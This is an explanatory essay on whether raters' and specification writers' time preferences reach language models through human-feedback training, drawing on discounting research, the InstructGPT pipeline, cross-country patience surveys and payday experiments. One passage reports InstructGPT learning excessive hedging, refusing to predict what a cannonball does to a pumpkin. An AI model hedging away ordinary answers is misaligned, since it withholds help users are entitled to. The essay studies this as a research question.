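# Whose time preferences get encoded in AI through human feedback data

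## What a time preference is and how human feedback could pass one to a model

A time preference is how much less (or more) someone values an outcome because it comes later. Economists and psychologists usually measure it by offering people a smaller sum soon or a larger sum later, and people differ widely in their choices. Users ask language models about similar tradeoffs when they seek advice on loans, savings, diets and degrees. Companies train these models partly on human feedback. Paid raters compare the models' answers, red-teamers provoke bad behavior so that the company can correct it, and a few people write down how the model ought to behave. If those people have unusual time preferences, a model might pick them up and pass them on to everyone who asks it for advice.

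A user who already owes money on two credit cards and is $300 short on rent might ask a chatbot whether to take a payday loan, a small loan due on the borrower's next payday. A fee of $15 per $100 is common in the US, according to the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's *What are the costs and fees for a payday loan?*. At that rate, the user would repay $345 two weeks later, which is an annual rate of almost 400%. Where state law allows it, a borrower who cannot repay can pay the $45 fee to extend the loan by two weeks and then owe $345 again, for a total of $90 in fees over four weeks.

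A chatbot could sensibly tell this user to take the loan, because late rent may cause worse trouble than a $45 fee. It could also sensibly advise skipping the loan, asking the landlord for two more weeks, and starting a budget that pays off the cards by next year. A rater comparing the two has to choose either the answer that favors relief now or the one that favors solvency next year.

### Discounting in formulas

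The oldest standard model is exponential discounting, in which value shrinks by the same proportion with every period of delay. In the notation of the *Survey of discounting models* (2013), a sum F that arrives after a time T has the present value

P = F · e^(−rT)

where r is the discount rate, the speed at which value falls with delay. A higher rate means less patience. Because r never changes, neither do the person's plans: as Cheung (2024), in *Time Preference*, explains, an exponential discounter who prefers the larger, later reward today will still prefer it when the smaller one is about to arrive.

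People do not discount the future at a constant rate. In *Psychology and Economics*, an MIT lecture course, Schilbach (2020) reports asking the class what sum in two weeks would be as good as $100 now. The mean answer was $120. If that rate held constant, the average student would be indifferent between $100 today and more than $11,400 in a year, which is absurd. People therefore demand less extra money for a two-week delay that starts months from now than for one that starts today.

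Hyperbolic discounting, the main alternative in psychology, is steep over short delays and flatter over long ones. *Does cross-modal discounting generalize to non-WEIRD cultures?* (2025) gives the usual form:

V = A / (1 + kD)

Here V is the present value of a reward A after a delay D, and k is the discount rate. In *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model*, Rios-Sialer, Darveshi and colleagues (2026) give a k of about 0.013 per day for human control subjects and lower values for the language models they tested. At the human rate, $85 in 30 days is worth 85 / (1 + 0.013 × 30) = 85 / 1.39, or about $61 now. An exponential discounter with a daily rate of 0.011 would value it nearly the same. The gap is larger at longer delays. For $85 a year from now, the hyperbolic value is about $15 and the exponential value is about $1.50.

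Hyperbolic discounting also leads people to change their minds. Our person with k = 0.013 would take $70 today over $85 in 30 days, because the $85 is worth only $61 to them now. If both payments are delayed by a year, the $70 is worth about $12 and the $85 about $14, so the same person plans to wait for the $85. But when the year is up, they face the original choice again and take the $70.

Economists mostly prefer a third version, quasi-hyperbolic discounting, which puts the whole anomaly into the present moment. In the form that MIT OpenCourseWare uses for teaching, a person at time t tries to maximize

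u_t + βδu_(t+1) + βδ²u_(t+2) + βδ³u_(t+3) + …

The u terms stand for how good each period is. The factor δ is ordinary discounting, applied period by period. When the factor β is below 1, it further reduces the value of everything that is not happening now, which is present bias. In *Present bias examples*, Collins considers someone with a weekly δ of 0.95 who can take $100 today or $110 next week. Without present bias, waiting is worth $104.50, so the person waits. With a β of 0.9, waiting is worth only about $94, so they take the $100. If the choice is instead between $100 next week and $110 the week after, the person waits, because β reduces the value of both sums by the same proportion.

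A high discount rate is different from present bias, and Cheung warns against inferring one from the other. Someone who discounts steeply but has no present bias will make short-sighted choices and stand by them, while someone with present bias makes choices they would have rejected in advance. Schilbach illustrates this with an experiment by Read and van Leeuwen, in which 74% of subjects chose fruit over chocolate to eat the following week, but 70% chose chocolate to eat the same day. If our borrower is present-biased and takes the loan tonight, they may be overriding a plan they made last month, and an adviser would have to decide whether to serve that plan or tonight's choice.

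Under the hyperbolic formula with k = 0.013, the $345 due in 14 days is equivalent to 345 / 1.182, or about $292 today. That is less than the $300 received, so on discounting alone the loan looks like a slight bargain. The break-even k is roughly 0.011, so two ordinary people could disagree about whether the loan is worth taking. This arithmetic is only a rough guide, for two reasons. First, the k of 0.013 comes from choices about money to receive, and people tend to discount gains more steeply than losses, so the repayment is probably equivalent to more than $292 today. Second, the formula values every dollar equally, but $300 that keeps someone housed is worth far more to them than another $300 would be. Researchers who ignore this difference can mistake need for impatience. Cheung concludes that the field still has no gold standard for measuring time preference.

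### Four things that go by one name

Much of the confusion about models and time preference comes from letting one phrase cover four different things.

The formulas above describe how people discount their own money. A typical test item offers $80 today or $85 in 157 days, and anyone with a k above about 0.0004 takes the $80. Even for money, a person's discount rate depends on the setting, though how impatient they are relative to other people seems fairly steady. *Time preferences are reliable across time-horizons and verbal versus experiential tasks* reports an experiment in which 63 students at NYU Shanghai chose between sooner and later rewards, with delays of seconds in some tasks and days in others. Students who were more impatient in one task tended to be more impatient in the others (the correlation between the two verbal tasks was 0.61), but their discount rates changed enormously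 with the time scale.

Judging what is good for another person over time is different from having a time preference of one's own. A chatbot has to make this judgment when it answers the payday question, and so does a rater who compares the two answers. Mráz and Shenk (2026), in *Intertemporal Preference Steering in Qwen3 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, put the standard money question to a model by describing a user who is offered one sum now or another later and wants to know which to choose. The model has no use for the money, so its answer can only be advice. People can run up debts themselves while urging a friend to save, so a rater's own k need not predict what they would tell a stranger.

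Another time preference is the weight someone gives to future generations. If the k of 0.013 per day applied to lives a century away, one life today would count as much as about 475 lives then. Hardly anyone who takes $80 sooner over $85 later means to endorse that. Whether people wait for their own money depends partly on self-control and on what they need this month, and neither affects how much a person born in 2126 matters.

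Finally, raters usually score an answer soon after the model produces it, long before anyone knows how the advice turned out. This can make a model short-sighted even if every rater is patient. A rater who scores a reassuring answer about a loan never sees the user's bank balance months later. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) ran into this problem in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*. They stopped asking raters whether an answer was "potentially harmful" because the question required too much speculation about how people would use the answer.

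Reinforcement learning, the method of training by reward, has its own "discount factor", γ, which sets how much later rewards count and is easily confused with a model's time preference. In the usual setup for human feedback, as Lambert describes it in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, one prompt and one answer make up a whole episode, the answer gets a single score, and γ equals 1. This means nothing is discounted within the episode, and the episode does not include outcomes a year later.

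### From ratings to a changed model

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a model towards answers that raters prefer. Ouyang and colleagues describe how OpenAI did this for InstructGPT, in three steps that became the standard method. OpenAI started with GPT-3, which had learned to predict the next word of internet text. About 40 contractors wrote examples of good answers, and GPT-3 learned to imitate those examples. The contractors then ranked between four and nine of the model's own answers to each of about 33,000 prompts.

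Those rankings trained a second model, the reward model, which takes a prompt and an answer and outputs a single number. Training raises the preferred answer's number relative to the other's, so that the gap between them reflects the odds that a rater would choose the preferred answer. In the third step, the main model writes answers to about 31,000 prompts, the reward model scores them in place of the raters, and the training algorithm makes high-scoring kinds of answer more likely. A penalty discourages large departures from the main model's starting behavior.

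If the raters tended to rank answers that offered relief now above answers that protected solvency next year, the reward model would learn to score relief higher, even on questions no rater had seen, and the main model would shift towards it. The shift would come from a habit that many raters shared, since one ranking of one payday answer would have almost no effect. Ouyang and colleagues found that reward models predicted the choices of raters outside their training group 69.6% of the time, against 72.4% for raters inside it, so most of what the reward models learned was common to the whole pool. But the test gives little evidence about people unlike the pool, since all these raters worked on the same project.

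Human feedback may well have passed a different trait, excessive hedging, to InstructGPT. When asked what happens to a pumpkin when a cannonball hits it at high speed, the model replied that there was no way to predict the outcome accurately. Ouyang and colleagues suspect this happened partly because they told raters to reward humility about what one knows, so the raters favored answers that hedged and the reward model learned that preference. If they are right, the hedging began with the researchers who wrote the instructions and reached the model through the raters' feedback.

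Raters are therefore only one of several groups that shape the feedback data. In the InstructGPT project, researchers wrote the guidelines and settled edge cases in a shared chat room, while OpenAI's customers supplied most of the prompts and so largely decided which questions came up. Red-teamers look for prompts that make a model behave badly. The developer can then add corrected examples to the training data, so the red-teamers' idea of harm shapes what the model learns to avoid. Companies still pay for such work. According to third-party notes titled *Anthropic*, on that company's April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview, its crowd workers do preference selection, safety evaluation and adversarial testing.

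Whoever writes a specification, a document on how a model should behave, has a more direct way to pass on a time preference. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) states that it plays a crucial role in training and directly shapes the model's behavior. Anthropic reports that it trained Claude Sonnet 5.5, released in September 2026, to behave in line with the values in that document. A specification can also replace human raters through AI feedback, in which a model applies the written principles and produces the ratings itself. The publisher Manning, presenting the 2026 edition of Lambert's book, says that model-generated material is increasingly replacing human annotation.

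Training has grown more complicated in other ways since 2022. Lambert describes Tülu 3, an openly documented recipe in which the model trains on about a million preference pairs, then earns reward for answers that a program can check. Checking a sum, for example, doesn't depend on anyone's time preferences. The developers of the most complex models have not released full details of their training, so outsiders can't tell how much of a current model's behavior comes from raters.

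### The argument in four premises

The case for worrying about inherited time preferences comes down to this:

1. People differ in time preference with their circumstances.
2. The people who supply feedback are unusual in those circumstances.
3. Their feedback expresses their time preference.
4. Training carries it into the model.

If all of this is true, a model will lean towards the time preference of the people behind its feedback. That lean could go in either direction. Raters who are short of cash might push a model towards immediate relief, while comfortable specification authors might push it towards later benefits. The argument is weaker than it looks because it needs every premise to be true. Someone who gives each of the four premises an 80% chance, and treats them as independent, should give only a 41% chance that all of them are true.

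The claim about circumstances would be false if differences in patience were mostly noise, or a fixed trait unrelated to how people live. The Shanghai experiment is evidence against noise, and earlier work cited in that study links patience to education and income. The direction of causation matters less here. If patient people stay in school longer and earn more as a result, a pool of low earners will still be less patient than average, even if having more money would not make any of them more patient. The direction becomes crucial if someone proposes to fix the problem by paying raters more.

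Whether a feedback pool is unusual should be judged against the people the model will advise. If the pool differs from those users in age or nationality but matches them in whatever affects discounting, the worry about unusual feedback fails. The InstructGPT raters were mostly English speakers living in the United States or Southeast Asia, and OpenAI chose them partly for how well they agreed with its researchers. We can't tell from this whether they had savings. The leanings of raters, red-teamers and authors could also cancel out.

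A skeptic could say that the weakest point seems to be the assumption that feedback expresses the rater's own time preference, because nobody asked the raters for it. Ouyang and colleagues told their raters to infer what the user wanted. If patient and impatient raters ranked the two payday answers the same way, the assumption would be false, however differently they handled their own money. Raters also have limited opportunity to express a time preference. Almost half of the InstructGPT prompts in the ranking data asked the model to generate text, and a choice between two short stories, for example, rarely involves a trade-off over time. When such a trade-off does come up, the rating combines it in one number with everything else the rater noticed. Lambert, in a chapter on the nature of preferences, adds that people's preferences drift, including while they label many examples in a row.

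In training, the premise would fail if a leaning showed up clearly in the ratings but not in the finished model. Disagreement among raters could cancel it out, the penalty on drifting could keep the model near its starting point, or a specification could override it. The model might also have had the leaning before it received any human feedback. *Temporal Preferences in Language Models for Long-Horizon Assistance* (2025) includes a model's explanation that it answered a now-or-later question by simulating a likely human response from its training data. A model's account of its own workings is poor evidence of how it reached an answer, but the internet text used in training is full of impatient people, and a model could learn from them without any ratings. The cleanest test would train copies of one starting model on feedback from raters of known and different patience, then check whether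 the copies answer questions like the payday loan differently.

Mráz and Shenk found a direction in the internal activity of the model Qwen3-32B that separates short-term from long-term answers, and they pushed the model along it both ways. When the reward was ten years away, the amount the model required was over 56 times as large when it was pushed towards the short term as when it was pushed towards the long term. They edited the model's activity as it ran, without raters, so the result shows that the leaning can shift, but not whether feedback shifts it. If AI feedback replaces human ratings entirely, raters can no longer pass their time preferences to the model, and the four premises then have to be checked for whoever wrote the principles that guide the AI feedback.

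## How patience varies between people and countries

The argument about inherited time preferences starts from the premise that people's patience varies with their circumstances. Large surveys mostly support this, finding that patience correlates with education, savings and nationality. But most of the variation is between people in the same country, and even a long questionnaire predicts patience poorly, so these findings are less useful to a company hiring raters than one might expect.

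### A survey of 61 countries

In a study published in 2022, researchers gave 13,629 people in 61 countries a series of choices. Each person first chose between about 10% of their country's average monthly household income now and a sum 10% larger in 12 months. For Americans, this meant $500 now or $550 in a year. The researchers then raised the later sum to $600 and then $750 for people who took the $500, and lowered it to $510 and then $505 for people who chose to wait. They repeated the sequence with bills to pay instead of money to receive, and again with gains ten times as large.

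Further questions tested whether people's choices were consistent. One checked for present bias by delaying both payments by another year. The researchers added up all the answers to get a score from 0 (always waits for gains and pays bills early) to 19 (always takes gains at once and puts off bills).

National averages on the 19-point scale ran from 7.1 in Japan to 14.1 in Argentina, with an overall mean of 10.3. People in richer countries scored slightly lower and people in more unequal countries slightly higher. The standardized coefficients were −0.07 for GDP per head and 0.09 for inequality. On the usual reading, each amounts to less than half a point. (The paper gives a confidence interval of 0.02 to 0.06 for the 0.09, so one of those numbers must be wrong, but the effect is small either way.) A person's income relative to their country's median had no significant effect on their score.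 Differences between countries never explained more than 20% of the variance.

People in poorer countries did not show more present bias than people in richer ones. If anything they showed slightly less, probably because someone who always takes the earlier money never reverses a choice. So if raters in poorer countries differ from those in richer ones, the more likely difference is a higher discount rate. A company shouldn't assume that they are more prone to abandon their plans.

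The sample has weaknesses. The researchers found most participants through online discussions, local organizations and social media, which brought in people who were younger, better educated and somewhat richer than average. They also discarded almost half of the 25,877 responses, many because they were incomplete, completed too quickly or from people who failed an attention check. Japan, where participants were the most patient on average, was also the only country where the researchers paid them.

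### Two surveys that link patience to circumstances

The Global Preference Survey, whose questions researchers have since put to language models, had much better sampling. *Global Evidence on Economic Preferences* (Falk, Becker and colleagues, 2018) reports that Gallup interviewed representative samples in 76 countries, 80,000 people in all. Each person made five choices between a payment today and a larger one in 12 months, and each answer determined the next offer. Five such choices have 32 possible outcomes, enough to estimate fairly precisely how much larger the later payment had to be for the person to wait. People also rated their willingness to give something up today for a later benefit, and this rating makes up 29% of the patience measure.

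Falk and colleagues found that the ten most patient countries were all in Western Europe or the English-speaking world. They report patience in standard deviations, a measure of how far people typically lie from the average. The United States, Canada and Australia together averaged 0.73 standard deviations above the world mean, while sub-Saharan Africa averaged 0.16 below it and South America 0.21 below. Average patience alone accounted for 39% of the variation between countries in the logarithm of income per head.

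Within countries, more patient people were also more likely to save and had more education. About 27% of people overall had saved in the previous year, and people one standard deviation more patient than others in their country were about 4 percentage points more likely to have done so. In the working-paper version of the same study, Falk, Becker and colleagues (2016) found that the link with education was statistically significant in 74% of countries.

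Reimers, Maylor and colleagues (2009), in *Associations between a one-shot delay discounting measure and age, income, education*, used a BBC website to offer 42,863 UK residents a single hypothetical choice between £45 in three days and £70 in three months. The sample split almost evenly between the two options. Each step up a four-level education scale multiplied the odds of taking the £45 by 0.81, and each step up a four-level income scale multiplied them by 0.90. If someone with only secondary schooling had a 50% chance of taking the £45, a postgraduate degree would lower it to about 35%. Moving from the lowest income bracket to the highest would lower a 50% chance to about 42%.

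With a sample that large, even weak effects are statistically significant. Reimers and colleagues would have been right 51.1% of the time if they had guessed the more popular answer for everyone. Using age, sex, education, income, weight, smoking and several other habits, they were right 58.2% of the time. Someone trying to identify impatient raters from their application forms would probably do no better.

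The evidence on age is less consistent. In the British data, patience rose fairly steadily between the ages of 21 and 65. In the Global Preference Survey, middle-aged people were the most patient in OECD countries (a group of mostly rich economies), but patience fell with age everywhere else. *Age-Related Differences in Delay Discounting* (Wan, Myerson and colleagues, 2024) compared people aged 35 to 50 with people aged 65 to 80 and found that the younger group discounted more steeply only if their household income was below $50,000. There was no age difference among people with household incomes above $80,000. Young raters could therefore be less patient than other people in their country if they live in Britain, but more patient if they live in a developing country.

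### Why the surveys disagree about income

The two studies' findings on income conflict less than they appear to, because the studies controlled for different things. The 61-country study found no detectable link between income and patience after controlling for assets, debts, education and employment. Greater assets did go with more patience, except among the very wealthiest. Reimers and colleagues controlled for education but had no data on assets, so the income effect they found may partly reflect savings. Correlations like these cannot show whether being short of money itself makes people less patient.

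The surveys also measured somewhat different things. In the 61-country data, people in poorer countries were more likely to take an immediate gain, just as in the Global Preference Survey. But this pattern did not appear in choices about when to pay a bill, and the 0 to 19 score combines both kinds of choice. The first set of choices also offered at most 50% extra for waiting a year, so a person who would have waited for 60% extra would have given the same answers as one who would have demanded five times the money. At the k of about 0.013 per day used in the previous section, a person would take $500 now over anything below roughly $2,870 in a year. People discount large sums less steeply than small ones, so few would demand that much, but the survey probably missed many differences among its less patient participants.

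Correlations with national income look stronger when we compare countries instead of people, because averaging over a thousand people removes most individual differences. Falk and colleagues found that 13.5% of the variance in patience lay between countries, and national income accounts for 39% of that portion. That is about 5% of the variation among individuals worldwide, so national income can correlate strongly with a country's average patience and still predict very little about any one person's.

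Inflation is another reason for the surveys to differ. Gallup's interviewers told people to assume that prices would stay the same. The 61-country researchers let inflation affect the answers and found that it had a strong effect, especially where prices were rising extremely fast. If prices rise by 50% in a year, $750 next year buys what $500 buys today, so even a perfectly patient person gains nothing by waiting. Argentina has had high inflation for years, and its score of 14.1 may partly reflect a sensible response to it. A rater who takes cash early for that reason might still give patient advice about exercise or study.

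To wait, people must also believe that the later payment will come. *Delaying gratification depends on social trust* includes an experiment in which 78 Americans read about a trustworthy, an untrustworthy and a neutral character, and then considered waiting for rewards from each. Their willingness to wait depended on how much they trusted the character. Somebody who has seen banks fail or employers withhold wages could reasonably take a smaller sum now. Distrust doesn't seem to explain the whole pattern across countries, though. In the Global Preference Survey, general trust in other people was only weakly correlated with patience at the country level, and patience still predicted national income when Falk and colleagues controlled for trust. However, they measured trust by asking whether people have good intentions, not whether a payment will arrive.

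The Global Preference Survey is better for comparing countries because its samples are representative and its measure is finer. Neither survey supports treating a particular person's low income as a sign of impatience.

### What happens to a rater pool that moves abroad

The share of variance between countries tells us how often a guess based on nationality would be wrong. Suppose that 20% of the variance in patience lies between countries and 80% within them, and set the overall standard deviation to 1. Variance is the square of the standard deviation, so country averages have a standard deviation of √0.20, or about 0.45. Now take two countries whose averages differ by that amount and pick one person at random from each. The difference between the two people has a mean of 0.45 and a standard deviation of √(0.80 + 0.80), or about 1.26. If patience follows a bell curve, the chance that the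 person from the less patient country is the more patient of the two is

Φ(−0.45 / 1.26) ≈ 0.36

where Φ gives the share of a standard bell curve below a given value. A guess based on nationality would therefore be wrong 36% of the time, compared with 50% for tossing a coin.

In the Global Preference Survey, the uncorrected share of variation in patience that lies between countries was 13.5%, which implies even more overlap between countries. That figure is probably too low, because errors in measuring individuals inflate the variation within countries. Even allowing for this, Falk and colleagues are confident that the true share is no higher than 50%. The share also depends on the question. In the working paper, it was 15.7% for the money choices and 7.3% for people's ratings of their own patience.

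The table shows the chance of a reversal when comparing one random person from each place, and when comparing the averages of 40 random people from each, which is about the size of the InstructGPT pool.

| Comparison | Gap between averages | One person from each place | Averages of 40 people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typical gap between countries, if 13.5% of variance lies between them | 0.37 standard deviations | 39% | 4% |
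| The same, if the share is 20% | 0.45 standard deviations | 36% | 1% |
| The same, if the share is 50% | 0.71 standard deviations | 24% | under 0.1% |
| US, Canada and Australia against sub-Saharan Africa | 0.89 standard deviations | 25% | under 0.1% |
| Japan against Argentina on the 0 to 19 score | 7 points | 8% | under 0.1% |

The last column matters more for training, because a reward model mostly learns what its raters have in common. In a pool of 40, individual differences largely cancel out, but a difference between national averages does not. If a company moved its rating work to a typical less patient country and hired at random there, the new pool would almost certainly be less patient than the old one, even though in more than a third of random pairs with one person from each country, the person from the new country would be more patient.

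The shift would usually be modest. Based on the link between patience and saving within countries, the share of people who had saved in the past year would be about 1.4 percentage points lower in a pool that was 0.37 standard deviations less patient. Even replacing a pool from the United States with one from a country at the sub-Saharan average would correspond to a drop of only about 3.4 points.

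However, companies don't hire raters at random. Rating work requires literacy, an internet connection and often a degree, all of which are likely to select for patience. In Britain, the difference in patience between people with a secondary education and people with a postgraduate degree is about 0.35 standard deviations, using a standard conversion. That is close to the typical difference between countries. If a company replaced school-leavers at home with graduates in a less patient country, its raters' average patience might hardly change. This assumes that education is about as strongly associated with patience abroad as in Britain, which nobody seems to have checked for raters. Still, it suggests that whom a company hires within a country can matter as much as which country it chooses.

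### What we know about online crowdworkers

Crowdworkers, who do short online tasks for small payments, are the closest discounting researchers have come to studying raters. Rotella, Fogg and colleagues (2019), in *Measuring delay discounting in a crowdsourced sample*, gave three discounting tests to 221 American workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for such tasks. The workers earned $1.20 for a survey of about ten minutes. The researchers shrank the sums in two of the tests to suit people used to small payments. One choice in these tests was between $0.11 today and $0.30 in a week.

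People who were impatient on one of the three tests tended to be impatient on the others, with correlations between 0.59 and 0.73. Steeper discounting was not associated with age or sex. It was only weakly linked to self-reported impulsiveness (0.13 to 0.18 on one standard questionnaire), less so than in earlier laboratory studies. It also had no detectable link to feeling worse off than other people, which counts against the expectation that the crowdworkers who feel most deprived are the least patient.

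Rotella and colleagues also paid about half of the workers according to some of their choices, while the rest chose between imaginary sums, as in all the large surveys above. Real payments made no detectable difference to how patient people were on average. But the correlations between discounting and traits such as impulsiveness were significant only among workers who chose between imaginary sums. If that result holds up, some published links between patience and other traits may come from how people fill in questionnaires. The sample was too small to establish this, since most of the differences between the two groups' correlations were not significant.

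The study does not show whether crowdworkers are more or less patient than other Americans, because it had no comparison group from the general population. Research on other kinds of workers does little to answer the question. *A systematic review of delay discounting among workers* found that only a minority of studies recorded details such as monthly salary, years in the job and type of work. For now, a claim that raters as a group are unusually impatient has to rely on evidence about people with similar education, assets and nationality.

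### Whether one person's patience stays the same

People's discount rates are usually thought to be fairly stable over time. If they changed completely from week to week, a pool of people could not have a stable leaning for a model to learn. Escobar, Morales-Chainé and colleagues (2023) call the stability of delay discounting over time well established in *Moderate Stability among Delay, Probability, and Effort Discounting in Humans*. In *A systematic review and meta-analysis of test-retest reliability and stability*, Gelino, Schlitzer and colleagues (2024) collected 262 measures of discounting from repeated tests of 39 samples. Falk and colleagues put the typical correlation between answers at two sittings at 0.5 to 0.6 for single questions like theirs.

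A recent experiment followed people more closely and found that their patience changed more. Wiegand (2026), in *Remote Experiments in Trust and Time*, reports on 153 University of Oregon students who joined a study with seven surveys over 12 weeks. In each survey, they chose between tickets for an earlier and a later draw for $300. The group became less patient over time, and models in which a person's time preference changes gave the best fit for 63% of the students. Wiegand and two co-authors suspect either a drift specific to those students in those months or an effect of answering the same questions repeatedly, rather than a general law.

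These findings are compatible because a correlation between two sittings measures whether people keep their positions relative to one another. A whole group can become less patient while its most patient members remain the most patient. Such a drift would shift a rater pool's average during a long project, whereas random changes in individuals would mostly cancel out.

A single test would be a poor way for a company to choose raters by their patience. With a correlation of 0.5 between sittings, raters who scored one standard deviation above average the first time would, on average, score only half a standard deviation above it the next time. The company would need to test each candidate several times, and to repeat the tests during the project in case the raters' patience had changed overall.

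## What shortage of money does to choices between now and later

People with savings tend to be more patient, but perhaps only because patient people save. If being short of money itself makes people impatient, a company could change its raters' time preferences by changing how much it pays them, or even which day it pays them. Experiments suggest that a shortage does make people more likely to choose money now over money later. The most likely reason is that they need the cash, which has little to do with how they would rate advice to a stranger.

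Scarcity, meaning too little money for current needs, could lead someone to take $70 today over $85 in a month for four reasons. They might have a bill due and no other way to pay it, which economists call a liquidity problem. They might doubt that the $85 will ever arrive. They might be so preoccupied with money worries that they hardly think about next month. Or years of scarcity might have changed their preferences, so that they would care less about later outcomes even if they had plenty of money. Someone who sees only the choice can't tell which reason applies, because all four lead to the same answer.

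### What changes at payday

Carvalho, Meier and Wang (2016), in *Poverty and Economic Decision-Making*, used payday to study how a shortage of money affects choices between now and later. They recruited 3,821 Americans with household incomes below $40,000 and randomly assigned them to receive an online survey either in the week before payday or just after it. Because the timing was random, differences in patience could not explain why one group had less money. In the larger of the two samples, the median bank balance was $1,000 before payday and $1,500 after it, and median spending over the past week was $400 before and $600 after.

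In the smaller sample, 1,060 people each made twelve choices about how to split $500 between an earlier and a later check, with interest on whatever they left for later. The earlier check would go out either that day or four weeks later, and about 1% of participants received real money according to one of their choices. Someone with present bias puts more into the earlier check when it goes out the same day than when it goes out in four weeks. People surveyed after payday put in about $5 less when it went out the same day, while people surveyed before payday put in about $5 more. The $10.60 gap was statistically significant but only about 2% of the $500.

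Otherwise, the two groups handled the money similarly. The researchers could rule out that the annual discount rate was more than about one percentage point higher before payday than after it. People who were short of cash also responded just as strongly to the interest rate, which suggests they were not ignoring the future.

Most of the same people then made choices about work. They could complete a shorter survey within 5 days or a 30-minute one within 35 days, and they later made the same choice with both deadlines pushed back by 85 days. Needing rent money is not a reason to put off a survey, so if a shortage of money affected choices only through liquidity, it should not affect these. If it made people care more about the present in general, it should affect choices about work as well as money. Carvalho and colleagues found present bias about work in both groups, with no significant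 difference between them.

A rough calculation shows how impatient a need for cash can make someone look. Suppose that the value of an extra dollar is inversely proportional to what a person is spending, a common assumption in economics. Someone who spends $400 in the week before payday and $600 in the week after it values an extra dollar 600 / 400 = 1.5 times as much before payday. They would take $100 before payday over anything less than $150 after it, even if they did not discount the future at all. If the two payments were 14 days apart, a researcher using the hyperbolic formula would solve

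100 = 150 / (1 + 14k)

and report a k of about 0.036 per day, nearly three times the 0.013 used earlier for a typical person. The true effect is probably smaller, since some of the spending after payday goes on bills that happen to fall due then. Still, a perfectly patient person could look very impatient for a week or two every month.

A person who can borrow cheaply can avoid this problem by putting this week's groceries on a credit card and waiting for the $150. The shift towards earlier money before payday was statistically significant among people without a credit card, but half as large and not significant among people with one. The difference between the groups was not itself significant, so this is weak support for the explanation.

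The finding about work is less secure than it looks. Its margin of error was about 5 percentage points on the monthly discount rate, and about 30% of the before-payday group in that sample started the survey after they had been paid. Both problems make a small effect easy to miss. The late starts would also shrink the measured effect on money, so $10.60 may be an underestimate.

If people short of money choose earlier payments mainly because they need the cash, a rater's bank balance should hardly affect their ratings. A rater three days from payday has a good reason to want their own money early, but they get no cash from preferring either of two answers about a stranger's payday loan. Their own shortage would matter only if they judged the user's situation as though it were theirs, and how people choose for others is a separate question.

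### Whether the later money will come

Doubt about being paid later can look almost exactly like present bias. Someone who thinks a promised payment has a 90% chance of arriving will need a promise of about $111 to give up $100 in hand. If they doubt all promises equally, regardless of the delay, their choices look like those of a person with a present-bias parameter (β) of 0.9.

Balakrishnan, Haushofer and Jakiela (2020), in *How soon is now?*, tried to remove this problem in an experiment with 494 people in Nairobi. They sent every payment through M-Pesa, Kenya's mobile money system, so that later payments would be as easy to collect and as certain to arrive as earlier ones. Participants, drawn from a population with median spending of about $1.50 a day, split sums worth about $4 or $6 between two dates. Same-day payments reached people's phones as they left the session in one version of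 the experiment, and near the close of business in the other.

Balakrishnan and colleagues found that when same-day money arrived at once, people valued later payments 8% to 10% less than immediate ones, beyond ordinary discounting. When it arrived at the end of the day, the reduction was under 1%. They also found no significant link between a person's time preference and how short of cash they were, and people didn't shift payments towards days when they expected to have little money.

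This seems to count against the liquidity explanation, because under it poor Kenyans should have shown the same pattern as poor Americans. But the American checks went out by mail and took at least a day to arrive, which the Kenyan evidence suggests is too late to trigger present bias. Both findings could be right if present bias applies mainly to money that is available at once, while a shortage of cash can last for days. Doubt about whether promised money will arrive could also explain part of the Kenyan result. That doubt may affect a payment due at five o'clock as well as one due in four weeks, but it hardly applies to money that reaches your phone as you walk out.

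Unlike a need for cash, doubt could easily affect advice. For the user who is $300 short on rent, the patient answer is to ask the landlord for two more weeks, which works only if the landlord agrees and then keeps his word. A rater whose employers have often paid late might reasonably score that answer lower. The lower score would reflect a belief about landlords rather than a time preference. It is unclear how often a shortage of money creates such doubts, because the Nairobi experiment was designed to exclude them.

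### Money worries and attention

In their 2013 book *Scarcity*, the economist Sendhil Mullainathan and the psychologist Eldar Shafir give the best-known account of how poverty affects decisions. They define scarcity as "having less than you feel you need" and argue that it changes how anyone thinks. Worrying about money uses up mental capacity, which they call a bandwidth tax. It also causes tunneling, in which people focus on the pressing problem and neglect everything else, including the future. If they are right, a rater worried about money might overlook next year's consequences for anyone, including a stranger.

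Much of the evidence for tunneling came from a game called Angry Blueberries, which Shah, Mullainathan and Shafir reported in 2012. They gave 68 players either 15 or 3 shots per level to fire at targets. Some players could borrow shots from later levels, losing two future shots for each one borrowed. The "poor" players, who had 3 shots per level, aimed for longer, borrowed a larger share of their budget, and scored worse when they could borrow than when they couldn't. Shah and his coauthors concluded that concentrating on the current level had led these players to neglect how many shots they would lose later by borrowing.

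tho Pesch, Langenhoff and Srinivasan (2026), in *Revisiting evidence for an attentional tunneling effect caused by scarcity*, reanalyzed the data and found a simpler explanation. With three shots per level, poor players ran out and had the option to borrow on 45% of levels, compared with 2% for rich players. When the option did come up, the poor took it 69% of the time and the rich took it every time. The poor players' longer aiming didn't make their shots any better either.

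In a new version of the game, tho Pesch and colleagues offered rich and poor players the same ten chances to give up shots now for insurance against a later loss. Eight of the ten policies were worth buying. Poor players bought 4.7 of them on average and rich players bought 4.9, a negligible difference. Poor players were less likely to buy the two bad policies. So in this game, being poor did not make people neglect the future.

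O'Donnell, Dev and colleagues (2021) had already tested the theory more widely in *Empirical audit and review and an assessment of evidentiary value in research*, repeating 20 scarcity experiments online with 2.5 times as many participants as the originals. Only four produced a significant result, and in six the effect went in the opposite direction. In three of the four successful replications, participants imagined or recalled being short of money and then made a financial or consumer decision.

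In *Stuck in Time* (Bickel, Wilson and colleagues, 2016), 599 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk read about a sudden change in their income, and those who imagined a loss then discounted the future more steeply. FORRT's *Effects of Perceived Scarcity on Financial Decision Making*, an entry in a database of replications, reports that perceived scarcity accounted for about 2% of the variation in how much people borrowed. Both results are roughly what we would expect if people wanted liquidity, because someone who pictures losing their income has an obvious reason to want cash. But liquidity doesn't explain why the workers who imagined a loss also discounted past gains and losses more steeply, since changing when they received money last year wouldn't help them pay next month's rent.

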